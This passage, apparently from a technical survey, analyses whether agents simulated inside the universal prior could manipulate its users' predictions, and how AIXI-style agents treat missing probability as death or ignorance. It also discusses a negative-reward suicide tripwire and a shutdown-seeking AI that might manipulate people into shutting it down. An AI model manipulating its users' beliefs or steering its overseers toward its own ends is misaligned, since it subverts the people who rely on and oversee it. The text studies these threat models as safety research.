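He had another reason to distrust beacons. If the inhabitants' machine gets a large share of the weight, it is probably one of the simplest machines that produce the user's data. But a much simpler machine could produce the contents of a plain, easily located region, so the output probably comes from the most complicated parts of their world, which would be hard to reshape. This reason seems weaker to me, because a region can be easy to locate and still hold a complicated message if somebody has put one there.

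Christiano's main reply was that an honest hypothesis needs an output rule too. None of the tables in Cohen's example would read a particular camera, because that takes many extra machine states. The comparison should cover all the ways of adding an output rule to a given physics. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of these rules read one particular camera on Earth, while $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who controlled those events would lose 600 bits by not knowing the output rule, but the honest hypothesis would lose 1000, so they would still be 400 bits ahead. They could also use many channels at once, so they wouldn't have to rely on one guess.

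Those numbers are invented, and Christiano gives two reasons why a rule such as "find some interesting structure and read it" might find the camera more easily than a mature civilisation's engineering projects. The camera exists earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting things. Xu adds that some simple rules read a cell at every tick, and it may be physically impossible to build a machine that changes a cell that fast. The agents would then have to use the simplest rule they can control.

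Cohen's objection therefore limits manipulation without ruling it out, because the agents can use only output rules that they can both guess and control. For manipulation to succeed, these rules need more combined weight than the rules that read the camera, and nobody has calculated either total.

### A competitor without agents

Cohen then questioned whether the agents should be compared with the camera. Agents who imitate the data of many different users give only a small share of their effort to any one camera. The same is true of a program that makes the anthropic update directly, without agents. Both programs need the same number of bits to single out the camera, so those bits cancel. The comparison then depends on whether writing the update into a program takes fewer bits than simulating a civilisation that decides to make it.

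Cohen gave rough estimates in bits. The ranges show where he thought his own estimate would probably fall after another hour of work.

| What the program has to specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to send the updated prior | 15 | 8–35 |
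| They decide to deviate at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96** | |
| **The update written directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

On the central estimates, the agents' total is 66 bits higher than the direct program's, so the direct program has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times their weight. The ranges are wide enough to allow the opposite result. If every estimate for the agents were at the bottom of its range, their total would be 47 bits, less than half the top figure for the direct program.

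The five bits for deviating mean that one civilisation in 32 would deviate. Cohen expected the other 31 to send accurate predictions because they would believe that their world stops running when its predictions fail. Christiano thought this belief was mistaken. In his version, the user reasons about what the prior would predict without running all the programs, so no world stops running when a prediction fails. He also pointed out that the last two penalties for the agents add up to 20 bits, so only one civilisation in a million would try to manipulate anyone. He found this fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

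His larger complaint was that the comparison was unfair. Cohen's direct program searches many possible worlds for important decisions. An adversarial program could search them for patterns that agents had built to influence the prior. This search would replace the first three entries in the table and most of the fourth. Cohen agreed that it would save many bits, although the program would still need to choose between conflicting patterns and turn them into bits. He first guessed that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length. Christiano thought the search for patterns was clearly shorter, because the agents can build whatever pattern is easiest to find.

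By then the disagreement had shrunk from 66 bits to perhaps 15, plus however many bits are needed for the agents to decide to deviate. The result was still uncertain. But Cohen did establish that a camera being hard to describe isn't enough for the agents to win, because they also have to beat a program that makes the same update without them.

### Predicting users of an incomputable prior

nostalgebraist's objection is about what the agents can know of their targets. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so agents in a computable world can't simulate a universe where somebody uses it. They can simulate universes where people use a computable substitute. But their behaviour affects the exact prior by definition, and it may not affect the substitute at all. People who build a predictor for practical use want answers quickly, so they would probably favour fast programs. The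 agents' program is extremely slow, since it has to run an entire universe, irrelevant galaxies included, before it predicts anything. nostalgebraist concludes that agents can influence the universal prior but can't understand it well enough to use that influence, while they can understand fast approximations but can't influence them.

Self-reference adds to the difficulty. Suppose the substitute does run the agents' program. To find out how their output will affect the user, the agents simulate a universe with a predictor in it, and that predictor simulates the agents. Each simulation runs more slowly than the world that contains it. The agents therefore send their own prediction long before they see their simulated copies send one. nostalgebraist allows that the agents might work out the result without simulating every step, but they would then have to forecast another world's history over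 an enormous stretch of time.

One commenter replied that manipulators often need only a partial understanding. An expert on a committee of ten that advises a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust and where the other nine experts are weak, and can use this to gain influence without building copies of the government and the other experts. Some game-playing programs work in a similar way. To choose a move in chess, a program should consider what its opponent expects it to do, what it would do in response, and so on. No program can follow this reasoning to the end, but a program can play quite well by assuming that moves beyond a certain depth are random.

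nostalgebraist answered that a small approximation error can have large effects, as it does in fluid dynamics. Air has very little viscosity, so it seems reasonable to assume that it has none. But any viscosity at all creates a thin boundary layer of air around a wing, and a model without this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The agents' approximation of the prior would contain other agents with a cruder approximation, who would contain others with a cruder one still. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the errors would stay small from one level to the next.

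Some participants tried to avoid this regress with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. If the agents always did the opposite of what the oracle predicted, its predictions about them would be random and no message could get through. But if the agents had $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two were consistent with being predicted, the oracle would settle 99 of the 100 bits. Participants disagreed about which case was closer to the universal prior and called for a formal model to study the question.

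Incomputability doesn't remove the worry about manipulation in general. Matolcsi's Oracle, for example, never calculates a universal prior, and its simulators only have to anticipate how a machine of that kind would reason. For the universal prior itself, nostalgebraist has shown that a step in Christiano's argument still needs a defence. The committee example makes it plausible that agents could learn enough to find a user. Keeping their weight is harder, because they have to predict the user's data symbol by symbol. If they gave each correct symbol 99% of the probability that an honest hypothesis gave it, they would lose about 0.0145 bits of weight per symbol. Over a million symbols, they would lose about 14,500 bits, far more than any head start Christiano has suggested. They could avoid this loss by simulating the user's history exactly, but that would take resources.

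### Rivals and costs

In 2018, the pseudonymous writer X4vier questioned whether the agents would think the effort worthwhile. They would have to simulate many possible universes, find the important decisions in them and work out which output channels to target. They would gain only a little influence, because many rivals with opposing values would be trying to influence the same decisions. X4vier suggested that the agents might prefer to use their computing power for things they valued for their own sake, such as running happy copies of themselves.

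Christiano answered that the agents would need to do the calculations only once and could then send the results through many channels. Xu similarly treats the amount of computation as fixed and expects civilisations with plenty of computing power to manage it. Both see an exception where predictions depend on precise historical detail, since the agents would then need very exact simulations that take a lot of computing power. Christiano conceded that this might make the universal prior benign once it has learned from real data. He thought it would help less if a user only reasons about the prior, because such a user can't tell whether the agents' simulation is exact either.

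Christiano thought that competition between manipulators did not weaken his argument. If few civilisations tried to manipulate the prior, each could gain a lot of influence, so more would join in until there was little left to gain. By then, manipulators would hold most of the weight. X4vier accepted this.

A simple model shows what the reply assumes. Give the honest hypothesis a weight of 1 and each civilisation that takes part a weight of a. Let full control of the decision be worth V to each of them, and let taking part cost c. When k civilisations take part, each gains aV/(1 + ka). If more join until this gain falls to c, the adversarial share of the weight is

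$$\frac{ka}{1+ka} = 1 - \frac{c}{aV}$$

If taking part uses resources worth 1% of V, then with a = 1, 99 civilisations take part and together hold 99% of the weight. With a = 1/1000, none takes part, because even the first would gain only about a tenth of what it used. Christiano's reply therefore works only if individual civilisations already have enough weight to make the attempt worthwhile, and that is part of what his critics deny.

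Cohen also doubted that the agents could make manipulation worth the weight it loses them by attempting it only occasionally. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $100, which is more than I am willing to pay. Buying it with a probability of 1% cuts my expected cost to $1, but I then get the shoes only one time in a hundred. The comparison holds for agents who start level with the honest hypothesis or behind it, but, as Christiano replied, it fails for agents who start so far ahead that they can lose most of their weight and stay ahead.

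Rival manipulators could dominate the prior and still push its predictions in opposite directions. Wyeth thinks that civilisations in simple worlds might share some values and so push the same way even without agreeing to. If they cancelled out exactly, nobody would control the decision, but the user would still lose most of the honest information. Suppose that manipulators hold 99% of the weight and split evenly on a yes-or-no question, while the honest hypothesis gives yes a probability of 100%. The user sees a 50.5% probability of yes.

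The agents might also choose to leave the prior alone. nostalgebraist pointed out that civilisations trying to work out which universe they are in could be victims as well as manipulators, and would all be better off if nobody manipulated anyone. If they reason alike, each may hold back, expecting the others to do the same. Xu considers a related possibility in which everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it and there is nothing to gain by influencing it. Both arguments fail if some users don't see the danger. A civilisation that never relies on the prior would also have no such reason to hold back.

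A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that users could protect themselves by resolving never to do what simulators want, so that simulators would have no reason to try to manipulate them. Another replied that manipulation looks to the user like an ordinary belief about what will happen, and the user needs some beliefs to choose an action. I think the reply is right about a user whose only source of predictions is the prior, but a user with independent grounds for suspicion is in a better position.

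### Conditions on the two worlds

Wyeth lists the obstacles separately for Adversaria, where the manipulators live, and Predictoria, where the user lives. For Adversaria, Wyeth first requires simple physics that gives rise to intelligent life. Life has to evolve there because, if the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it would be simpler to use that description to point directly at the user in Predictoria. Adversaria's inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and must have enough computing power to run the simulations. If other civilisations have the same idea, they may have to coordinate, which could be difficult because inhabitants of computable worlds have no access to the universal prior and may not be able to reason well about one another.

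Abram Demski noticed that life probably has to evolve fairly early in Adversaria's history, because a program may need many bits to point to a simulation that runs very late. A typical time around 10⁶⁰ ticks, for example, takes about 200 bits to specify. Adding instructions to speed up evolution would again require extra bits to describe intelligence. Xu notes, however, that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a rule that starts at a late but simply described time need not be much longer than one that starts at zero. A civilisation that knew this could have its message ready at those times. This would make the timing problem much less serious, provided that the civilisation lasts long enough and can control the right place at the right moment.

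Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, because otherwise Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately, because a user who can't work out what the simulators want can't change their actions to please them. The user doesn't need to understand the simulators' motives, though, if the simulators directly alter the predicted consequences of an action.

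A long list of conditions can hurt the adversarial hypotheses less than it appears to. If one simple world in ten met each of six conditions, and the conditions were independent, one world in a million would meet them all, and the adversarial hypotheses would lose about 20 bits. That loss would be decisive if they started level with the honest hypotheses, but trivial if they started 400 bits ahead. The conditions on Predictoria are different because they concern the user's own universe. If that universe is incomputable, for example, even the honest hypothesis can't describe it exactly, and the usual comparison between program lengths no longer applies.

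If Wyeth is right that any advantage Adversaria has is small, a loss of 20 bits would matter a great deal.

### The difference in bits

Cohen's competitor adds a third program length, $\ell_D$, to the earlier comparison between the agents' program ($\ell_A$) and the honest one ($\ell_H$). As before, w is the probability that the agents make the attempt. If both the agents and the direct program divide their effort equally among T targets, and all three programs predict the data equally well, the agents come out ahead roughly when

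$$\ell_A + \log_2\frac{1}{w} \;<\; \min\left(\ell_H - \log_2 T,\;\; \ell_D\right)$$

The number of targets matters only in the comparison with the camera. Christiano's best evidence is that $\ell_H$ is large, and Cohen's best reply is that $\ell_D$ may be small.

Small errors in these lengths make a big difference. Agents have about 0.1% of the combined weight if they are ten bits behind their best competitor, and about 99.9% if they are ten bits ahead. The published estimates are not nearly that precise. Kosoy, in the discussion under Xu's essay, expects malign hypotheses to have an astronomical advantage for any agent with a Cartesian viewpoint, while Wyeth expects rough equality, and in Cohen's table the agents are 66 bits behind. A reviewer of Xu's essay complained that nobody had tried to count how many programs below a given length contain civilisations of would-be manipulators and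 how many contain people who use the prior to make decisions.

The count would also depend on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe the choice of machine as a big open question with no answer in sight. The 100-bit constant that Hutter considers reasonable is larger than the gap in Cohen's table. Even on a fixed machine, writing out all three programs wouldn't settle the comparison, because no general method can confirm that a program is the shortest that does its job.

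## Treating the missing probability as death

Whatever their weight, what adversarial hypotheses can do with missing probability depends on how the user interprets it. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the agent's chance of dying. They argue that an agent in this theory is only its policy, which accepts only histories that end with a percept. If the environment sends no percept, the policy has no input, so the agent takes no action and the interaction stops for good.

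The chance of dying after a given action is therefore the share of the probability that is missing there. If a hypothesis with 1% of the weight stops after some action and all the others continue, AIXI assigns a 1% chance to dying there. The definition is very general, since for any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures lose exactly those amounts. Death here means only that the percepts stop, without reference to hardware or bodies.

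### A death state that pays nothing

One could also model death as a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. The reward in that percept determines how bad dying is, but the observation is irrelevant because the agent's actions no longer matter. An environment with a trap could also leave some probability unassigned, so it seems the agent could die either by entering the trap or through the missing probability.

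Martin and colleagues show that an agent that maximises reward can't distinguish missing probability from a probability of death. They start from any leaky environment μ and build a second environment μ′ with one extra percept, the death percept, whose reward is 0. The ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, and the death percept gets the missing probability. If the ordinary percepts have a total probability of 0.7 after some action in μ, the death percept has probability 0.3 in μ′. Once the death percept appears, it repeats with probability 1. The probabilities in μ′ always sum to one, so μ′ is a proper measure.

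Their Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in μ and μ′. To prove it, they write out the value in μ′ and separate the histories in which the agent is still alive at time t from those in which it has died:

$$V^\pi_{\mu'} = \sum_{t}\gamma_t \sum_{\text{alive at } t} r_t\,\mu^\pi(h_{1:t}) \;+\; \sum_t \gamma_t \cdot 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{dead at } t)$$

The living histories have the same probabilities in both environments, so the first sum is the value in μ. The second sum is zero because every reward in it is zero.

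The theorem requires the recursive value function. Under Hutter's older definition, an action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the history is worth nothing. But if a trap with zero reward replaces the ending, the history never ends and the reward of 1 counts.

An agent that uses the recursive rule therefore behaves as if death gave zero reward, although nobody specified that value. Martin and colleagues add that an agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death to reason about it effectively. The result also applies to each hypothesis in a mixture, so a program that stops after an action has the same effect on the agent's choice as one that predicts zero reward from then on.

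### Shifting the rewards

In most of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing important. An agent that chooses between 3 and 5 makes the same choice between 103 and 105. Leike and Hutter note that this holds if the environment is a proper measure. To see what happens otherwise, let $S^\pi(t)$ be the probability that the history lasts at least t cycles under policy π. Adding c to every reward gives

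$$V^\pi_{r+c} = V^\pi_r + c\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,S^\pi(t)$$

If no probability leaks, S is always 1, and every policy gains the same amount. If some does leak, policies that survive longer receive the extra c more often, so a positive c rewards survival and a negative c penalizes it. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change how policies rank, because it scales every value by the same factor and leaves zero unchanged.

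Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about the extreme case, in which an action leads to certain and immediate death. Such an action has a value of zero, since every future reward has probability zero. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every way of surviving has a negative value, and the agent chooses death whenever it can (Theorem 8).

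Suppose an agent has two actions and the discount factors $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, which sum to 1. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.4 in every cycle, forever. "Jump" ends the percepts immediately. The table shows what happens when the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. In the last column, death is an explicit state in the environment, so its reward also falls by 1.

| | Stay | Jump, percepts end | Jump, explicit death state |
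|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Every reward lowered by 1 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With the original rewards, the agent stays under either model of death. After the shift, it jumps if death is modeled as missing probability and stays if death is an explicit state, even though the shift changes only the scale on which the designer records rewards. When death is missing probability, it is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0.

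Neither theorem covers an ordinary risk of death. Suppose a third action has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts and otherwise gives a reward of 0.9 in every cycle forever. Its value is 0.45, so the agent prefers it to staying, which is worth 0.4, even though no reward is negative. If the designer adds 0.2 to every reward, staying is worth 0.6 and the gamble only 0.55, so the agent stays. The preference changes when the added amount passes 0.1. An agent with positive rewards can therefore accept a risk of death in exchange for higher rewards. The designer affects how much risk it accepts, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the zero point of the reward scale.

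The gamble is a better guide to AIXI than Theorems 7 and 8, which Martin and colleagues prove for an agent that already knows the true environment. AIXI never assigns death a probability of 1, because its mixture always includes programs that keep sending percepts after any action. Shifting the rewards can still reverse its choices, as the formula above shows.

Martin and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity could be used as a safety device. Designers could give an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Other proposed "tripwires" rely on a condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent might get around. This one wouldn't require designers to specify such a condition. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that a safe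 means of self-destruction would be hard to provide. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes something similar, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and defends it against the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down.

### Where histories end

In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues against treating the missing probability as death. He points out that histories are likely to end after prefixes with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that such moments need not be dangerous.

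The prior tends to put more weight on a history ending after a simple prefix than after a complex one. For any string x, one can write a program that prints x and then loops forever without printing anything more. This program is only slightly longer than the shortest program for x, so up to a constant factor the prior puts at least $2^{-K(x)}$ on a history that stops exactly there. Suppose an agent has received the same percept in every cycle. A typical number of around a million takes about 20 more bits to describe than 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$. A program that stops printing after exactly 1,048,576 cycles therefore has about a million times the weight of one that stops after a typical number of that size, even if nothing dangerous happens in that cycle.

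Wyeth grants that some simple prefixes may mark the agent's destruction, which is relatively easy to specify because it can happen only once. But many other simple prefixes have nothing to do with destruction, and he finds it more natural to think of those as places where a model breaks down.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the prior's ordinary mistakes follow a similar pattern. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) proves that on a computable sequence, the probability of a wrong symbol at step n is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, where the constant depends on the sequence. Large errors can therefore come only at steps with short descriptions, such as round numbers. That is no reason to stop treating the prior's predictions of wrong symbols as probabilities. The proof doesn't carry over to endings, because it needs a probability that an algorithm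 can approximate from below, and missing probability is a difference between two such quantities. Endings do differ importantly from wrong symbols, because an agent never observes its own ending, so its experience can never confirm a hypothesis that predicts one.

Wyeth also argues that AIXI could expect its body to be destroyed and still expect percepts. AIXI has a Cartesian viewpoint in Kosoy's sense. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. If its machinery were smashed, AIXI might predict a black screen, or a world that carries on while its buttons no longer do anything. Wyeth says that he often pictures the time after his own death similarly.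 Even without any missing probability, an agent with these expectations might sensibly protect its body, because losing it would leave the agent unable to earn rewards.

Whether destruction shows up as missing probability depends on the output channels of the hypotheses that AIXI believes. One channel might read the voltage at a fixed place inside the camera. If somebody smashes the camera, this channel keeps reading that place and prints whatever the debris produces. Another channel might find a working camera and print its signal. Once there is no working camera, it prints nothing, and the program's whole share of the probability goes missing. Both channels print the same data while the camera works, so AIXI can favour one over the other only because its description is shorter.

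Wyeth concludes that the death reading is "flawed in both directions", since percepts can end without destruction and destruction can happen without an end to percepts. This criticism doesn't affect the theorems, which concern agents whose percepts stop for any reason, but it weakens the step from the theorems to real machines. Suppose the tripwire's designers use rewards from −1 to 0, and the agent expects a wrecked reward sensor to report −1 forever. Wrecking itself would then be the worst thing it could do. If it expected the wrecked sensor to report 0, it would have as strong a reason to wreck itself as if its percepts ended. The tripwire works only if the agent makes the right predictions about what its wrecked sensor will report, and the designers have no obvious way to ensure that.

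Wyeth was once less critical of this interpretation. In what is evidently his comment under *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, he faults another writer's discussion of AIXI and death for ignoring programs that never halt but stop sending percepts. He writes that these can be viewed as death and may be likely in some cases. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, he says the interpretation hasn't been sufficiently justified. Wyeth and Hutter call it the "mainstream" view, but they likewise know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

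### Taking the programs at their word

This reading is attractive mainly because it takes each program literally. A program that prints three symbols and then loops becomes the complete hypothesis that the data end after three symbols. Wyeth and Hutter show that this is mathematically sound, since every semimeasure that starts with a total probability of 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together. In that distribution, the probability that the history ends at x equals the missing mass at x.

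So the seemingly missing probability belongs to finite histories, which the usual notation doesn't list separately. A user who accepts this can calculate expected values in the ordinary way, but one who treats the gap as ignorance must either rescale the predictions or adopt a rule for making decisions when several probability distributions remain possible.

What the user does need is a value for histories that end. Zero comes from the recursive value function, and the death reading itself doesn't require it. One could instead credit the agent with some reward ρ for every cycle it misses:

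$$V^\pi_{\rho} = V^\pi + \rho\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,\bigl(1 - S^\pi(t)\bigr)$$

Adding c to ρ and to all the other rewards now raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the agent's choices no longer depend on where the designer puts zero. The explicit death state in the table has the same effect. The strange behaviour in Theorem 8 therefore comes from a faulty unstated default, which the designer can correct. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) says that any extension of its results to AIXI must specify, among other things, the treatment of termination and the reward convention. The formula shows why a designer should choose these two together.

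The prior provides no basis for choosing ρ, though. An agent that cares only about its own future rewards might set ρ to zero, on a scale where zero is neither good nor bad. An agent that plans for the world after its death would want different values for different endings, which a single number couldn't express.

There is also a technical reason to keep ρ at zero and the other rewards at zero or above. An algorithm can approximate a lower semicomputable environment only from below, by running programs for longer and finding more of the percepts they produce. When no reward is negative, each discovery can only raise the estimated value of a policy, so the estimates rise towards the true value. With negative rewards, a program that seemed to have stopped may later produce another percept with a reward of −1, which lowers the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value function is then no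 longer lower semicomputable in general. The same can happen if ρ is positive, because the estimate treats the program as having ended until its next percept appears.

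## Treating the missing probability as ignorance

Under the death reading, every program that stops counts as a prediction that the data will stop. Wyeth and Hutter propose a weaker reading, in which the program simply makes no prediction, just as a weather service that publishes no forecast for Sunday hasn't predicted that Sunday won't come. On this view, the missing probability is belief that the prior hasn't assigned to any particular continuation, and the user needs a rule for acting on it.

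### Programs as forecasters

Reading missing mass as death requires treating each program in the mixture as a candidate for the whole truth about the data. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a user can instead treat the mixture as a practical way of pooling forecasts, without believing that any single forecaster is right about the world. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth calls the literal view either an over-interpretation or an extra philosophical commitment. He adds that most theorems in this field already assume a true environment that never ends, so only the agent's beliefs allow for an ending.

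Sterkenburg is sceptical of any interpretation of the missing probability, and regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity for having a class with a universal member. He also objects to reading the missing probability as the end of the universe. Sequence prediction is supposed to be fully general because one can encode anything in a binary sequence, so one should be able to encode the end of the universe there too.

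Approximation gives another reason to prefer the ignorance reading. Anyone who approximates the prior can run each program only for a limited time. If the user stops after a million steps, they can't distinguish a program that would print its next bit after a billion steps from one in an endless loop. Wyeth suggests treating both as having made no prediction. It would be odd to count the slow program's probability as a chance of death.

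### From a semimeasure to a set of distributions

A semimeasure, as the literature usually defines it, gives probabilities only to events of the form "the sequence begins with x". To calculate expected values, a user also needs probabilities for events such as "the total reward exceeds 5". Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem supplies them in two steps. The first is the distribution P over finite and infinite sequences that the death reading already uses:

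$$\nu(x) = P(x\ldots) + \sum_{y} P(xy)$$

Here P(x…) is the probability of an infinite sequence that begins with x, and y runs over all finite strings, including the empty one. As before, P(x) is the missing mass at x.

The second step takes the finite sequences out again. For any event S that concerns infinite sequences,

$$\nu(S) = P(S) + \sum_{x\,:\,\text{all continuations of } x \text{ are in } S} P(x)$$

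So a history that stopped counts towards an event only if every possible continuation would make the event happen. A program that prints 01 and stops counts in full towards "the second bit is 1". It counts towards neither "the third bit is 1" nor "the third bit is 0".

For the leaky hypothesis introduced at the start, which produces nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces fair coin flips, P gives 1/2 to the empty sequence and spreads the other half evenly over the infinite sequences. "The first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" then each get 1/4, but "the first bit is 0 or 1" gets 1.

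Such numbers make sense as lower bounds. The credal set, which Wyeth and Hutter call the core, contains every ordinary distribution p over infinite sequences with p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every event S. In the example, each member of the set is an equal mixture of fair coin flips and any distribution, so the chance of a 0 can be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Wyeth pictures a malevolent character called Murphy who takes the probability missing at each history and spreads it however he likes over the continuations of that history. Probability missing after 01, for example, has to stay on sequences that begin with 01.

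Updating a credal set takes care because probability that went missing earlier can still affect later predictions. Suppose the first bit is 0. The leaky hypothesis loses no probability after the first symbol, so it gives another 0 a probability of exactly 1/2. But if the user updates every distribution in the set separately, the probability of another 0 ranges from 1/6 to 5/6, because Murphy may have assigned the missing half to sequences that begin with 0, with any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter's rule avoids this by considering only probability that goes missing at the current history or later. They show that, under this rule, a policy that was best at the outset remains best at every later time, except on histories to which the agent gave probability zero.

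### The worst case as an integral

A cautious user might value each policy at its lowest expected utility over the credal set and choose the policy for which this figure is highest. Decision theorists call this the max-min rule. Searching an infinite set of distributions for the lowest value sounds laborious, but the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, gets it directly from the semimeasure. For a payoff f that is never negative,

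$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db$$

The formula divides the payoff into thin layers and weights each layer by the probability that the payoff reaches it. The same formula gives the ordinary expected value when the probabilities are exact, but here ν provides only lower bounds on them.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if the first bit is 0 and 3 if it is 1. Every sequence pays at least 1, so the first unit counts in full. Only sequences that begin with 1 pay the other two units, and under the leaky hypothesis these sequences have a lower bound of 1/4, so the bet is worth 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5. Murphy's method gives the same value, because he puts the whole missing half on sequences that begin with 0, which leaves a 3/4 chance of winning 1 and a 1/4 chance of winning 3. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1995 that the two methods agree for bounded payoffs on a class of set functions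 that, according to Wyeth and Hutter, includes these semimeasures.

There is also a third route to the same number. Give each stopped history the utility of its worst possible continuation, and then take an ordinary expectation under P:

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \mathbf{E}_P[\underline{u}], \qquad \underline{u}(x) = \inf_{\omega \text{ extends } x} u(\omega)$$

An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst can make the same choices as one that treats it as a chance of death. Suppose utility is the discounted sum of rewards, the lowest possible reward is 0, and a history stops after ten cycles. In the worst continuation, every later reward is 0, so the total is whatever the agent had collected by then. The recursive value function assigns the same total. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the reward sum equals the recursive value whenever the set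 of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative number and includes 0, so the two agents make the same choices under those conditions.

The equality fails when the lowest possible reward m is some other number. Writing $S^\pi(t)$ for the probability that the history lasts at least t cycles under policy π, as before,

$$\oint \Bigl(\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\Bigr)\,d\nu^\pi = V_\nu^\pi + m\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,\bigl(1 - S^\pi(t)\bigr)$$

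This is the earlier formula for crediting a dead agent with a reward ρ per missed cycle, with ρ set to m. It solves the problem with shifted rewards, because lowering every reward by 1 also lowers m by 1.

In exchange, the agent's choices now depend on its list of possible rewards, including rewards that have never occurred. Take the earlier choice between staying for 0.4 per cycle and jumping, which ends the percepts. If 0 is the lowest reward on the list, jumping is worth 0. Adding −10 to the list lowers that value to −10, although nothing in the world has changed. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately extend the list. The true rewards run from 0 to 1, but the agent's hypotheses can predict rewards as low as some large negative number −L, which makes the agent wary of anything new. When a hypothesis leaves a reward undefined, they mention that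 one can normalise, substitute a default value (they use 0 for simplicity), or keep the modelled rewards between 0 and 1 and substitute −L, which they recognise as a case of the Choquet integral. They expect their results to hold under normalisation and under any default between −L and 1.

The death reading is the more flexible of the two because it lets a user value an ending above the worst continuation. For example, if rewards range from −1 to 0 and a history that ends keeps its total so far, ending is better than many continuations. Wyeth and Hutter note that their Choquet integrals cannot represent the most general preferences of this kind. The third formula does, however, turn every Choquet value into an ordinary expected utility over finite and infinite histories.

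Under their definition, the worst continuation also includes the agent's own future actions, because the credal set is defined over whole histories. This makes no difference when utility is a sum of rewards, since the worst continuation then gives a reward of m at every step whatever the agent does. It could matter for a utility function that penalises particular actions, because the agent would have to value the missing probability as though it might later take actions that its own policy rules out.

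### Approximating the worst case

Wyeth and Hutter give conditions under which an algorithm can approximate the pessimistic value from below. The environment and the utility function must be approximable from below, and the utility must be non-negative and continuous. When the algorithm finds a new percept, it moves some probability from a stopped history to a longer one. The longer history has fewer possible continuations, so its worst continuation can't be worse than before, and the estimate never falls. The algorithm can also approximate the value of the best policy from below, by working on all the policies in parallel and keeping track of the highest estimate. Other ways of valuing endings can lose this property, as a positive ρ did.

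Continuity means, roughly, that the distant future can change the utility only a little. Without it, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can claim a reward once, at any time t, and receives 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. It always gets more by claiming one step later, but gets nothing if it never claims.

The gain in computability is modest, and being easier to approximate doesn't make a value the right one to maximise. Leike and Hutter had already shown that an algorithm can approach nearly optimal AIXI policies in the limit, using only limit computable values, so Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their result doesn't directly improve on it. Their result may help to prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with caps on program length and running time, converges to the ideal, depending on the strength of AIXItl's proof system. Their paper only outlines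 the main proofs.

### Is pessimism justified?

Wyeth and Hutter concede that their reading "does not inherently justify pessimism in the face of ignorance". Wyeth is blunter in his informal account, where he writes that he isn't a big fan of imprecise probability and sees no obvious philosophical reason to expect the worst from what one doesn't know. (Kosoy has argued for pessimism in her own theory of learning agents.)

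One reader of his post offered a partial defence. An agent such as AIXI gets good results by optimising, and it can't optimise a part of the world it knows nothing about. Unless somebody else there is helping or opposing it, its results will probably be about average, which is much worse than what it can achieve where it has knowledge. This is a sensible argument for caution, but it supports valuing the gap at the average reward rather than the minimum. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 per cycle. An agent that already gets 0.9 per cycle should then avoid the unknown, while one that gets 0.3 should choose it. Under the max-min rule with a lowest reward of 0, both would avoid it.

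The Hurwicz rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, covers the positions in between. It takes a weighted average of the best case and the worst case over the credal set:

$$H_\alpha(\pi) = \alpha \max_{p}\,\mathbf{E}_p[u] + (1-\alpha)\min_{p}\,\mathbf{E}_p[u]$$

With α = 0 this is the max-min rule, and with α = 1 the agent assumes the best possible outcome for everything it doesn't know. Wyeth mentions the rule because the universal prior may already lean towards both extremes, since short programs can produce the worst or the best continuation of a simple history.

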